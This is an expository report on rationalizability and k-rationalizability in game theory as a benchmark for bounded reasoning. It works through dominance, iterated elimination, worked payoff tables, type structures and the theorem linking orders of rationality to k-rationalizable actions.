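# Rationalizability and k-rationalizability as the benchmark for bounded reasoning in games

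## Games, beliefs and best replies

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. An action is rationalizable if a rational player could choose it while believing that the other players are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on without end. An action is k-rationalizable if it survives the first k steps of that reasoning. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the idea independently and published it in the same issue of *Econometrica*. People in laboratory games often behave as if they stop reasoning about one another after a few steps, and economists have used the k-rationalizable actions as a benchmark for how far they reasoned.

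### A game with two players

A one-shot game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each player chooses once, without seeing what the others choose. The payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values the outcome, all things considered, so it need not be money. Under complete information, every player knows everyone's available actions and payoffs.

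The running example has two players, Row and Column. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 5, 0 |

Row wants to choose Up if Column chooses Left, and Down if Column chooses Right. Row cannot see Column's choice, so Row must act on a belief about play, which is a probability distribution over the other player's actions. Some papers call this a conjecture. Column has only two actions, so a single number describes Row's belief. Let q be the probability that Row assigns to Right.

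Row's expected payoff from an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Up yields (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q, and Down yields (1 − q) × 0 + q × 5 = 5q. Down is at least as good as Up when 5q ≥ 1 − q, which means q ≥ 1/6. At q = 1/6, both actions have an expected payoff of 5/6.

An action with the highest expected payoff under a given belief is a best reply to that belief. Up is a best reply when q is at most 1/6, and Down is a best reply when q is at least 1/6. A player is rational if the chosen action is a best reply to the player's own belief. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) use the word the same way in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*. This definition doesn't require the belief to be correct. If Row thinks Left and Right are equally likely, choosing Down for its expected payoff of 2.5 is rational, even if Column chooses Left and Row gets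 0. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), argues that games need no special concept of rationality, because other people's actions, like the weather, are uncertain facts about which an agent has degrees of belief.

### Strict dominance

Column's problem is easier than Row's because Column gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, whatever Row does. Left therefore strictly dominates Right. It has the higher expected payoff under every belief Column could hold, so a rational Column never chooses Right.

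An action can also be strictly dominated by a random mixture of other actions when no single action dominates it. Suppose Row also has a third action, Safe, which pays 1/2 in either column. Neither Up nor Down dominates Safe, because Up pays 0 against Right and Down pays 0 against Left. But if Row rolls a die and plays Down on a six and Up otherwise, the average payoff is 5/6 against Left (five chances in six of getting 1) and 5/6 against Right (one chance in six of getting 5), so the mixture beats Safe in both columns. No belief can justify Safe either, because the better of Up and Down has an expected payoff of at least 5/6 for every q.

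If Safe's payoff were exactly 5/6, the mixture would no longer strictly dominate it, and Safe would be a best reply to q = 1/6. More generally, Liu and Ziegler (2025) recall in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* that in a finite two-player game, an action is a best reply to some belief exactly when no single action or mixture strictly dominates it. This equivalence depends on payoffs whose averages are meaningful. Bonanno (2015), in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, works mostly with payoffs that only rank the outcomes, and in that setting defines strict dominance by single actions alone.

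### What follows from rationality alone

Bernheim asked whether rationality by itself restricts what players may expect of one another, and therefore what they may choose. Pearce asked what an observer can conclude about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and the information they have. The usual answer in economics at the time was a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the actions the others actually choose. The only Nash equilibrium in the example is Up with Left. At Down with Left, Row would gain by switching to Up, and in either cell under Right, Column would gain by switching to Left.

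Players who choose simultaneously reply to what they expect the others to do, so a Nash equilibrium requires their expectations to match what happens. Aumann and Brandenburger showed that if every player is rational, knows his or her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has to know that anybody else is rational. They also proved a two-player version in which the players know each other's beliefs about play instead of each other's actions. If both players also know the payoffs and know that both are rational, then their beliefs, read as random mixtures of actions, form an equilibrium. This second result needs stronger conditions when there are three or more players. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by luck.

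Bernheim granted that players could form accurate expectations of each other's actions by talking beforehand, since if they agree on an equilibrium, each has reason to expect the others to keep to it. Custom can also produce such expectations, but less reliably. He took up Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building, but a native and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious place to meet. Bernheim held that repeating the game does not solve the problem either, because fully rational players who know that a game will recur are playing a different, longer game. He also considered less rational players who simply reply each round to what the others did in the last one. Under mild conditions their choices approach the rationalizable actions,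 but they need not approach a Nash equilibrium.

In the two-by-two game the distinction makes no difference in the end. Once Row believes Column to be rational, Row gives Right probability 0 and chooses Up, which is the equilibrium action. Bernheim's own example shows that such reasoning need not lead to the equilibrium. Two players, A and B, have four actions each, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose their second action, for a payoff of 3 each. But A can reasonably choose the first action, expecting B to choose the third. B's third action is a best reply if B expects A's third; A's third is a best reply if A expects B's first; and B's first is a best reply if B expects A's first. This chain of beliefs can repeat forever without either player being irrational, so it justifies the first and third actions of both players. No belief justifies B's fourth action, and A's fourth makes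 sense only if A expects B's fourth. If the two players use only their first and third actions and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each, more than the equilibrium payoff.

Rationality and the belief in it therefore rule out some actions, though often fewer than equilibrium does. Bernheim found that many games have a large number of rationalizable actions, sometimes a continuum, and he regarded this as a severe problem for a theory meant to predict behaviour. This is a fair argument for equilibrium. The argument for rationalizability is that equilibrium assumes correct beliefs, and this assumption is least secure when people play a game for the first time and have no precedent to go by. Liu and Ziegler also doubt the assumption in those situations.

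### Knowledge and belief

Bernheim assumed that players treat the choices of others as uncertain events, and that it is common knowledge that all of them maximize expected payoff: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. More recent papers mostly replace "knowledge" with "belief". In this literature, believing something means giving it probability 1, so a belief can be false, whereas anything a person knows must be true. Suppose Row chooses Up, certain that Column will choose Left, but Column carelessly chooses Right. Row's belief was false and so was not knowledge, but choosing Up was still rational.

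Papers differ in how they use "know" and "believe". Aumann and Brandenburger write "know" where they mean "give probability 1 to", and they explain that this makes their results stronger, because if probability 1 is enough to produce an equilibrium, absolute certainty is too. From here on, believing a statement, such as "Column is rational", means giving it probability 1, while a belief about play is a probability distribution over actions. Common belief in rationality means that everyone believes the others are rational, believes that the others believe this of each other, and so on at every level.

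Bonanno proved that replacing belief with knowledge, which excludes mistakes, does not change which actions are possible. For every combination of actions compatible with common belief in rationality, he constructed a situation in which the players choose that combination and all their beliefs are true. Knowledge does give sharper predictions if one also requires that a rational player never choose an action when some alternative does at least as well in every case the player considers possible and better in at least one.

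Row does not have to be certain that Column is rational to choose Up. If Row is 90 per cent sure, Row gives Right a probability of at most 1/10, which is below the threshold of 1/6, and still chooses Up. At 80 per cent, Row may give Right a probability as high as 1/5, and Down can become the best reply. Because Row chooses Up whether certain or 90 per cent sure, an observer cannot tell from that choice which belief Row holds.

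### Counting orders of rationality

Descriptions of the form "she believes that he believes" soon become hard to follow, so it helps to number them. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, count how many times the word "rational" occurs in the longest statement that is true of a player, provided that all the shorter ones are also true. We call this count the player's "order of rationality".

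| Order | What holds of Row | What Row may choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row is rational | Up or Down |
| 2 | Row is also sure that Column is rational | Up |
| 3 | Row is also sure that Column believes Row to be rational | Up |

Order 1 determines Column's choice and order 2 determines Row's. Higher orders change nothing in this game, but longer games of the same kind can distinguish between them. Kneeland (2015) used an experiment designed for this purpose in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* and estimated that 93 per cent of participants reached at least order 1, 71 per cent at least order 2, 44 per cent at least order 3 and 22 per cent at least order 4.

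### Bounded reasoning, proofs and experiments

In this report, a player has bounded reasoning if their order of rationality is finite. The term is narrower than "bounded rationality", which Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. A player with bounded reasoning may still calculate flawlessly. For example, a Row player who thinks Left and Right are equally likely correctly calculates that Down is worth 2.5, but has no belief that Column is rational.

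Row may lack the belief either because Row cannot follow a chain of "I think that you think" beyond a certain length, or because Row can follow it easily but does not accept it. Friedenberg and Kneeland illustrate the second reason with two attorneys, Ann and Bob, who have often faced each other. Ann's experience may make her unwilling to believe that Bob is rational, or that Bob thinks she is. Bernheim had the first reason in mind when he defined k-rationalizable actions in 1984, remarking that people were unlikely to check their beliefs for consistency through more than a finite number of levels. Liu and Ziegler find that level-k models, which assume some unreasoned starting behaviour and let each level of player reply to the level below, usually do not distinguish between the two reasons.

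A proof can establish what a given order of rationality permits. For example, the payoffs and the definitions imply that a Row of order 2 chooses Up. Finding out how many people are of order 2 requires observing their choices. If Row chooses Down, Row's order is at most 1. If Row chooses Up, we learn almost nothing about Row's order, because a Row who never looked at Column's payoffs and happens to give Right one chance in ten also chooses Up. Choices alone therefore reveal only the highest order consistent with what a player did. Friedenberg and Kneeland limit themselves to identifying that highest order. Kneeland's earlier experiment was designed to identify the player's actual order, which required a further assumption about how players reason.

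Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that the choice of game can affect, and even invalidate, the order of rationality an experimenter infers. Payoffs are another problem, because an experimenter can set them only in money. Suppose the numbers in the example are dollars and a generous Column chooses Right, giving up one dollar to let Row earn five. Column is rational but is playing a game with different payoffs from those in the table. A Row who foresees the generosity will choose Down, and an experimenter who treats the dollars as payoffs will put Row at order 1 at most, however carefully Row has thought about Column.

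## How k-rationalizability is defined and computed

In the two-by-two game, Row first ruled out Right and then Down. The definition of k-rationalizability generalizes these two steps into a procedure for any game.

### The recursion

Let S(0) contain every action of every player. An action belongs to S(k + 1) if it is a best reply to some belief that puts probability 1 on the other players' actions in S(k). The k-rationalizable actions are the members of S(k), and the rationalizable actions are those that belong to S(k) for every k. *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) and *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (Liu and Ziegler, 2026) both define the sets this way. In the two-by-two game, S(1) contains Up, Down and Left. S(2) and every later set contain only Up and Left.

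To survive a round, an action must be a best reply to at least one belief allowed in that round, and this belief may differ from round to round. For instance, Up survives the first round because it is a best reply to q = 1/10. In the second round, Row must give Right probability 0, which rules out that belief. Up survives again because it is also a best reply to the new belief, but Down is eliminated because it is not. In every round, a best reply must do at least as well as all the player's original actions, including any that earlier rounds removed.

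The sets never grow as k increases. When Column has fewer actions left, Row has fewer possible beliefs about Column's play, so no new action can become a best response for Row. In a finite game, the sets also never become empty. As long as every player has an action left, each player can form a belief about what the others will do, and with finitely many actions, at least one gives the highest expected payoff under that belief.

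The procedure ends once a round removes nothing, because the next round would start from the same beliefs and also remove nothing. Every earlier round removes at least one action and each player keeps at least one, so two players with m and n actions need at most m + n − 2 rounds. A two-by-two game therefore needs at most two rounds, as Liu and Ziegler note. They also give a three-by-two game that takes the full three rounds, with one action removed in each until both players have one left.

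The recursion tracks only actions. Linking it to players' beliefs about one another's beliefs requires a type structure, a mathematical object that encodes those beliefs.

### The undercutting game

Brandenburger and colleagues illustrate the recursion with a game in which two players each name a whole number from 1 up to a maximum, here 5. A player's payoff is 1 if they name exactly one less than the other player, or if both name 1, since 1 can't be undercut. Otherwise it is 0. The table shows a player's own payoff and applies to both players.

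| Own number | Other names 1 | Other names 2 | Other names 3 | Other names 4 | Other names 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naming 5 never earns a positive payoff, and under any belief some lower number has a positive expected payoff, so 5 is never a best reply. Each of the other numbers is a best reply to the number just above it, so the first round removes only 5. Since 4 earns a positive payoff only against 5, the second round removes 4 for the same reason.

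| Round | Number removed | When that number pays | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Never | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Only against 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Only against 4 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Only against 3 | 1 |

The number 3 is 2-rationalizable but not 3-rationalizable. A player can rationally name 3 if they expect the other to name 4, and the other can rationally name 4 if they expect 5. The reasoning can't be extended another step, because no rational player names 5. A player who names 3 can therefore believe that the other player is rational, but cannot also believe that the other player believes the same about them.

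Elimination takes more rounds when players may choose higher numbers. If the undercutting game allows numbers up to 100, only 1 is rationalizable, but eliminating the others takes 99 rounds, and after three rounds every number up to 97 remains. Bernheim proved that for large enough k, every k-rationalizable action lies close to a rationalizable one if payoffs vary continuously and the action sets are closed and bounded. He added that k was unlikely to be that large in practice, and the 99 rounds needed in this game support his caution.

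### Strict dominance and best replies

Applying the definition directly requires searching through infinitely many possible beliefs. In a finite two-player game, one can check for strict dominance instead, because the actions that are never best replies are exactly the strictly dominated ones.

To prove one direction, suppose a mixture does better than action x in every column. It then has a higher expected payoff than x under every belief about the columns. That payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of the actions in the mixture, so under each belief at least one of them also does better than x. Which action does better may depend on the belief, but x is never a best response.

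For the other direction, suppose that no mixture strictly dominates x. We need to find a belief that makes x a best response. With two columns, each of Row's mixtures corresponds to a point in the plane whose coordinates are its payoff minus x's payoff in the left and right columns. Let D be the set of these points. D contains the origin, since x itself is one of the mixtures. Because a mixture of two mixtures is again a mixture, D is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

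Let P be the set of points whose coordinates are all strictly positive. A point in both D and P would correspond to a mixture that beats x in every column, and by assumption there is none. Since D and P are convex and have no point in common, a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two columns, can pass between them by the separating hyperplane theorem. This means there are weights, one for each column and not all zero, and a constant c, such that the weighted sum of the coordinates is at most c for every point in D and at least c for every point in P.

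The constant must be 0. It cannot be negative, because the origin belongs to D, and it cannot be positive, because P contains points arbitrarily close to the origin. No weight can be negative, because a point in P with a large enough coordinate in that column would then have a negative weighted sum. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, which form the belief we need. Under this belief no mixture has a positive expected advantage over x, so x is a best reply.

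For example, the action Safe pays 1/2 in either column. Relative to Safe's payoffs, Up is the point (1/2, −1/2) and Down is (−1/2, 9/2). The mixture that plays Up with probability 5/6 is the point (1/3, 1/3), which lies in P. If Safe paid 5/6 instead, the line from Up to Down would pass through the origin, and the separating weights would be the belief q = 1/6.

Pearce proved this equivalence in his 1984 paper, and it also follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. The minimax proof uses a zero-sum game in which one player picks a replacement for x, the other picks a column, and the first player receives the replacement's advantage over x. If x is never a best reply, the first player can gain whenever they know the probabilities with which the other player will pick each column. If a mixture strictly dominates x, the first player can guarantee an expected gain without knowing those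 probabilities. By the minimax theorem, the first player can secure the same expected gain either way, so the two conditions are equivalent.

### Rounds of elimination

It follows that k rounds of eliminating strictly dominated actions leave exactly the k-rationalizable actions, provided that each round removes all the dominated actions of both players at once. Suppose the two procedures agree after k rounds. In the remaining game, an action is not strictly dominated exactly when it is a best reply, among the remaining actions, to some belief about the other player's remaining actions. The recursion also compares the action with those already removed, but this doesn't change the result, because any best reply to such a belief in the original game belongs to S(k + 1), and hence to S(k), so it has not been removed.

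In *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, Apt points out that the founding papers differ, since Bernheim compares an action with all the original ones and Pearce only with those not yet eliminated. Apt shows that the two versions agree whenever every belief has a best reply, a condition that can fail only when a player has infinitely many actions.

In the undercutting game, naming 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probability 1/4 each has an expected payoff of 1/4 against every number, so this mixture strictly dominates 5. No single number dominates 5, because each has a payoff of 0 against some number. Comparing only single actions would eliminate nothing from this game. To check whether a mixture strictly dominates an action x, a computer can use standard linear programming to find the mixture with the largest guaranteed advantage over x across all columns. If that advantage is positive, x is eliminated.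 The advantage is 1/4 over the number 5 and 1/3 over Safe in its original form.

The result also depends on the players' attitudes to risk. Suppose the payoffs in the example with Safe are dollars, and Row values an amount of money at its square root. Up is then worth 1 against Left, Down about 2.24 against Right, and Safe about 0.71 either way. If Row gives Right a probability of 0.3, Up has an expected value of 0.70, Down 0.67 and Safe 0.71. Safe is now a best reply, but an analyst who treated the dollars as payoffs would eliminate it.

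More risk aversion can add actions to the k-rationalizable sets but never removes any. If an action x survives a round of elimination, then for every mixture there is some column where x pays at least as much as the mixture does on average. In that column x's payoff is certain and the mixture's is a gamble, so a more risk-averse player still finds x at least as good. An experimenter who ignores risk aversion may therefore eliminate actions that are k-rationalizable for a risk-averse player. The undercutting game avoids this problem because it has only two possible prizes, and a player who prefers the larger one wants the best chance of winning it, whatever their risk aversion.

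### Best-reply sets and chains of conjectures

One can also define rationalizable actions without counting rounds. A best-reply set contains some actions for each player, each of which is a best reply to a belief that puts probability 1 on the other players' actions in the set. An action in a finite game is rationalizable exactly when it belongs to such a set.

To see why, take any best-reply set. All its actions are in S(0). If they are all in S(k), each is a best reply to a belief about actions in S(k), so each is also in S(k + 1), and no round removes it. When the recursion stops, each remaining action is a best reply to a belief about the remaining actions, so the remaining actions form a best-reply set. It is the largest one because it contains every other. A Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses a single action is a best-reply set with one action per player, so its actions are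 rationalizable.

Bernheim defined rationalizability using a system of conjectures, which lists the actions that A thinks B might choose, those that A thinks B thinks A might choose, and so on without end. The system is consistent if every action on each list is a best reply to some belief about the next list. An action is rationalizable for A if it is a best reply to a belief about the first list in a consistent system. A best-reply set provides such a system, because the lists can alternate forever between B's and A's actions from the set. Conversely, A's rationalizable action and all the actions listed in the consistent system behind it together form a best-reply set. Requiring consistency only for the first k steps, counting A's own choice as the first, gives the k-rationalizable actions.

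### Bernheim's four-by-four game

In the game Bernheim used to introduce these chains, A has the following payoffs.

| A's payoff | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| **a2** | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| **a3** | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **a4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The next table gives B's payoffs, with B's actions in the rows.

| B's payoff | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
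| **b1** | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **b2** | 5 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| **b3** | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| **b4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first round removes only b4. If B plays b1 and b3 with equal probability, B's average payoff is 3.5 against a1 or a3, 2 against a2, and 0 against a4, which is more than b4 gives in each case. No single action strictly dominates b4, since b1 does worse against a3, b2 against a4, and b3 against a1. a4 survives this round because its payoff of 10 against b4 makes it a best reply if A thinks b4 is likely enough. A must give b4 a probability of at least 3/13, and 3/13 is enough only if A puts all the remaining probability on b2.

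Once b4 is gone, a4 pays 0 against every remaining action, while a2 pays at least 3, so the second round removes a4. The elimination stops there. In the cycle a1, b3, a3, b1, each action is a best reply to the next, and the last is a best reply to the first. Each best reply pays 7, and the next best action pays 5. These four actions therefore form a best-reply set. So do a2 and b2, which are best replies to each other and pay 3. The union of the two sets is the largest best-reply set, with three actions for each player.

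The pair a2 and b2 is also the only Nash equilibrium, even if players may choose at random. Players in equilibrium use only rationalizable actions, so neither a4 nor b4 is used. Against each of b1, b2 and b3, a2 gives A an expected payoff at least 1 higher than a coin toss between a1 and a3. No belief about these three actions can therefore make both a1 and a3 best replies, so A uses at most one of them in equilibrium.

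Suppose A uses a1 and not a3. Then B does better with b2 than with b3 whether A chooses a1 or a2, so B does not use b3. But if B does not use b3, A does better with a2 than with a1, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument with the first and third actions exchanged rules out a3. This leaves a2, and B's best reply to it is b2.

Bernheim points out that players who use only their first and third actions can average more than the equilibrium payoff, but each must be confident of the other's choice for these actions to be best replies. If A thinks B will choose b1 or b3, then a1 is a best reply only when A gives b3 a probability of at least 5/7. If A thinks the two equally likely, a2 is better because it yields 5 against either. The cycle proves that a1 and a3 are rationalizable, but an uncertain player has good reason to choose a2.

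### The order of elimination

Analysts often eliminate actions one at a time, or deal with one player before the other. In a finite game, the order doesn't affect the final set if they remove only strictly dominated actions and continue until no more can be removed.

Iterated deletion of strictly dominated actions never removes a rationalizable action. Each rationalizable action is a best reply to some belief that puts weight only on the opponents' rationalizable actions. As long as those actions remain in the game, the action they justify is not strictly dominated, so no rationalizable action can be the first to be deleted.

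It remains to show that every action left at the end is rationalizable. Since none of them is strictly dominated, each is the best of those remaining against some belief about the others' remaining actions. Suppose a removed action did better against this belief, and let b be the removed action with the highest expected payoff. Then no action in the original game does better than b against this belief. But when the analyst removed b, some mixture of the actions then in the game did better than b against this belief, so at least one action in that mixture did too, which is a contradiction. The remaining actions therefore form a best-reply set, and all of them are rationalizable.

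Bernheim wrote in a footnote that the order of elimination matters when there are more than two players. For strict dominance in finite games it does not, and Apt derives this from a more general result. *Relative Strength of Strategy Elimination Procedures* (2007) explains why order independence still needs a proof for the usual procedure. That procedure checks for dominance only among the actions currently in the game, so a dominated action can become undominated if the action that dominates it is missing. For example, Left strictly dominates Right in the two-by-two game, but nothing dominates Right in a smaller game where it is Column's only action. If one always checks against the original actions instead, a dominated action stays dominated in every smaller game, and order independence follows automatically.

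The order of elimination does affect the intermediate sets. In the undercutting game, an analyst who removes Row's 5 before considering Column's strategies can remove Column's 5 and 4 together. The final answer is still 1, but the number of rounds no longer corresponds to an order of rationality.

### Weak dominance

One action weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players choose, and better in at least one case. If weakly dominated actions are also eliminated, the final set can depend on the order of elimination.

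| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If the analyst removes Top first, Right weakly dominates Left, because it does better against Bottom and equally well against Middle. Column then plays Right, and Row gets 3. If the analyst removes Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and Row gets 2. If the analyst removes Top and Bottom together, Column gets 1 from either action, so Left and Right both survive. Eliminating strictly dominated actions would remove nothing, because every action is a best reply to some action of the other player.

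Strict dominance does not have this weakness because the better action has a higher payoff in every column, so it remains better when some columns are removed. A weakly dominant action may have a higher payoff in only one column and tie in the others, so removing that column removes its advantage.

In a finite game, an action is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to a belief that assigns positive probability to every possible choice by the others. But repeated elimination requires the player to assign removed actions probability 0. Apt cites this conflict as the reason his results on order independence do not extend to beliefs that give every choice positive probability.

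Weakly dominated actions can therefore be rationalizable. Bernheim credits Mark Machina with an extreme example, in which two players each name a positive whole number. The player with the lower number wins 1 from the other, and neither wins if the numbers are equal. Naming 1 weakly dominates every other choice. Yet every number is rationalizable, because it is a best reply to the next number up, which is a best reply to the one after that, and so on. This depends on there being no highest number. With a limit of 5, naming 1 strictly dominates naming 5, then naming 4 once 5 is eliminated, and so on until only 1 is left.

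Bernheim thought a weakly dominated choice could be rational, since a player who is sure the others will avoid some actions loses nothing by ignoring those actions. But he found such certainty implausible, and proposed a stricter version of rationalizability in which players choose every action with at least some tiny probability. This extra requirement is a judgement about which beliefs are reasonable, and does not follow from rationality and the belief in it.

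### Permitted actions and predictions

The k-rationalizable set lists permitted actions without assigning them probabilities. In Bernheim's game it permits nine of the sixteen combinations, including a1 with b1, where A expects b3 and gets 0. It gives no reason to think that these nine are equally likely, or that a2 is more common than a1. Treating a player's rationalizable actions as equally likely would be an additional assumption about behaviour.

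In some games, k-rationalizability excludes no actions. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. For both players, each side is a best reply to some belief about what the other will show, so both actions are k-rationalizable for every k, and therefore rationalizable.

Where the sets do shrink, they yield predictions that data can contradict. If everyone in the undercutting game has an order of rationality of at least 2, nobody names 4 or 5. A single choice of 4 refutes the assumption, as long as the payoffs are right and the player did not choose by mistake. We learn much less from low numbers. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to name any number from 1 to 5 wins with probability 2/5 by naming 1, and with probability at most 1/5 by naming anything else. So 1 is the best reply for someone who has given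 no thought to the other player's reasoning, and it is also the only choice that survives all four rounds.

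## Theorems: what k-rationalizability assumes about belief in rationality

We cannot use the recursion to distinguish a player who names 1 after working through every round from one who names it without considering the other player's reasoning. To state what a player of a given order believes, we need a model that records each player's beliefs about the other's choice, about the other's beliefs, and so on. Epistemic game theory provides such models.

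### Types and belief maps

A player's first-order belief is about the other player's action. The second-order belief is a probability distribution over combinations of the other player's action and first-order belief. The third-order belief also covers the other player's second-order belief, and the hierarchy continues without end, so nobody can write it out in full.

In 1967 John Harsanyi introduced type structures, a compact way to describe players' beliefs about a game. A type structure gives each player a set of types and a belief map, which assigns to each type a probability distribution over the other player's actions and types. A type is therefore a label for everything a player believes about the game. Types do not affect the payoffs, which all players know.

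Brandenburger and colleagues illustrate this with the undercutting game in which players name 1, 2 or 3. Both players have the same three possible types, and each type is certain of one combination of the other player's action and type.

| Player's type | Number expected from the other | Type expected of the other | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **t1** | 1 | t1 | 1 |
| **t2** | 2 | t3 | 1 |
| **t3** | 3 | t3 | 2 |

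A player of type t2 expects the opponent to name 2 and to be of type t3. Anyone of type t3 expects their opponent to name 3, so the t2 player's second-order belief is that the opponent will name 2 while expecting 3. Type t3 also expects to face another t3, who in turn expects a 3, and this gives the t2 player's third-order belief. We can keep reading the table this way indefinitely, so its three rows encode complete infinite hierarchies of beliefs.

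Tan and Werlang (1988) point out in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games* that only a player's belief about play enters that player's expected payoff. Higher-order beliefs matter because assumptions about them restrict what the player can believe about play. For example, a player who is sure that the other is rational cannot expect a 3.

### Rationality and belief in rationality

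Rationality is a property of an action-type pair. Naming 1 is rational for types t1 and t2 but not for type t3, whose best reply is 2. Let R(1) be the set of all pairs in which the action is a best reply to the type's belief about play.

For every m ≥ 1, R(m + 1) contains the pairs in R(m) whose type gives probability 1 to the other player's pair being in R(m). A player whose pair is in R(m) has an order of rationality of at least m. Many papers describe such a player as satisfying "rationality and (m − 1)th-order belief in rationality".

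In the example, R(1) contains three pairs: 1 with t1, 1 with t2, and 2 with t3. A player of type t3 expects the other to combine 3 with t3, which is not in R(1), so t3 is not in R(2). A player of type t2 expects 2 with t3, which is in R(1) but not in R(2), so t2 is in R(2) but not in R(3).

| Set | Pairs it contains |
|---|---|
| **R(1)** | 1 with t1, 1 with t2, 2 with t3 |
| **R(2)** | 1 with t1, 1 with t2 |
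| **R(3) and all later sets** | 1 with t1 |

A player of type t1 expects the other player to be of type t1 and to name 1, and the pair (1, t1) belongs to every set. When both players are of this type and name 1, they have common belief in rationality.

### The benchmark theorem

Only the numbers 1 and 2 appear in R(1), and only 1 appears in R(2). These are exactly the 1-rationalizable and 2-rationalizable numbers in this game. The benchmark theorem explains why the two procedures agree. In any type structure, a player whose pair is in R(m) chooses an m-rationalizable action, and if the type structure is complete, every m-rationalizable action also appears in some pair in R(m).

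A type structure is complete if every probability distribution over the other player's actions and types is the belief of some type. The three-type example is not complete, since it has no type that considers 1 and 2 equally likely. No finite structure can be complete, because even two actions allow infinitely many beliefs. However, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a complete structure in 1985.

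The proof of the first part is by induction. If a pair is in R(1), its action is a best reply to some belief about play, which is what S(1) requires. Suppose the claim holds for m, and take any pair in R(m + 1). Its type gives probability 1 to the other player's pair being in R(m), and by assumption every action in R(m) belongs to S(m). The type's belief about play therefore puts probability 1 on S(m). The pair's action is a best reply to this belief, so it belongs to S(m + 1).

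For the second part, any 1-rationalizable action is a best reply to some belief about the other player's actions. We can extend this belief to cover the other player's types in any way we like. By completeness, some type holds the extended belief, and the action together with this type is in R(1).

Suppose next that every m-rationalizable action appears in R(m), and take an action a in S(m + 1). It is a best reply to a belief that puts probability 1 on the other player's actions in S(m). For each such action b, choose a type that forms a pair with b in R(m). Then construct a belief that gives each of these pairs the probability that the original belief gave to its action. By completeness, some type t holds this new belief. The action a is a best reply for t, and t gives probability 1 to R(m), and therefore also to the larger sets R(1), ..., R(m − 1). The pair (a, t) is therefore in R(m +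 1), which completes the proof.

For example, suppose the numbers go up to 5 and a player names 3. The construction gives this player type t, who expects the other player to name 4 and be of type u. Type u expects a 5. The pair (4, u) is in R(1) but not R(2), so (3, t) is in R(2) but not R(3).

### Type structures that leave beliefs out

The second part of the theorem can fail if the type structure is not complete. Brandenburger and colleagues consider an undercutting game in which no type gives any probability to the highest number. If the maximum is 5, naming 4 is worthwhile only against 5, so no type has 4 as a best reply, even though 4 is 1-rationalizable. The structure's unstated assumption about beliefs rules out 4, although rationality alone appears to do so.

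*Iterated Dominance Revisited* (Friedenberg and Keisler, 2020) gives an example in which the missing beliefs have more plausible content. Ann chooses a row and Bob a column, and Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

R is strictly dominated for Bob. Once R is removed, D is strictly dominated for Ann. This leaves U and M for Ann, and L and C for Bob. If each player has only one type, with Ann certain of L and Bob certain of U, common belief in rationality permits only U and L. Two people with a firm custom of playing U and L might have these beliefs, which rule out M and C.

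If Ann instead has three types, one certain of each column, and Bob has two, one certain of U and the other of M, all four rationalizable actions return. These five types are enough, so completeness is sufficient but not necessary for the second part of the theorem. Completeness works for every set of payoffs, so the types don't have to be chosen to suit the game.

Friedenberg and Keisler distinguish two reasons for using the rationalizable set. An analyst who does not know the players' beliefs has to allow for every type structure, and the rationalizable actions are exactly those that at least one type structure permits. The players know what they consider possible, and a smaller set may be the right prediction for them. An experimenter who matches strangers in a laboratory is usually in the analyst's position.

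### Common belief in rationality

Players have common belief in rationality if their pairs are in R(m) for every m. By the first part of the theorem, the actions in these pairs are in S(m) for every m and are therefore rationalizable.

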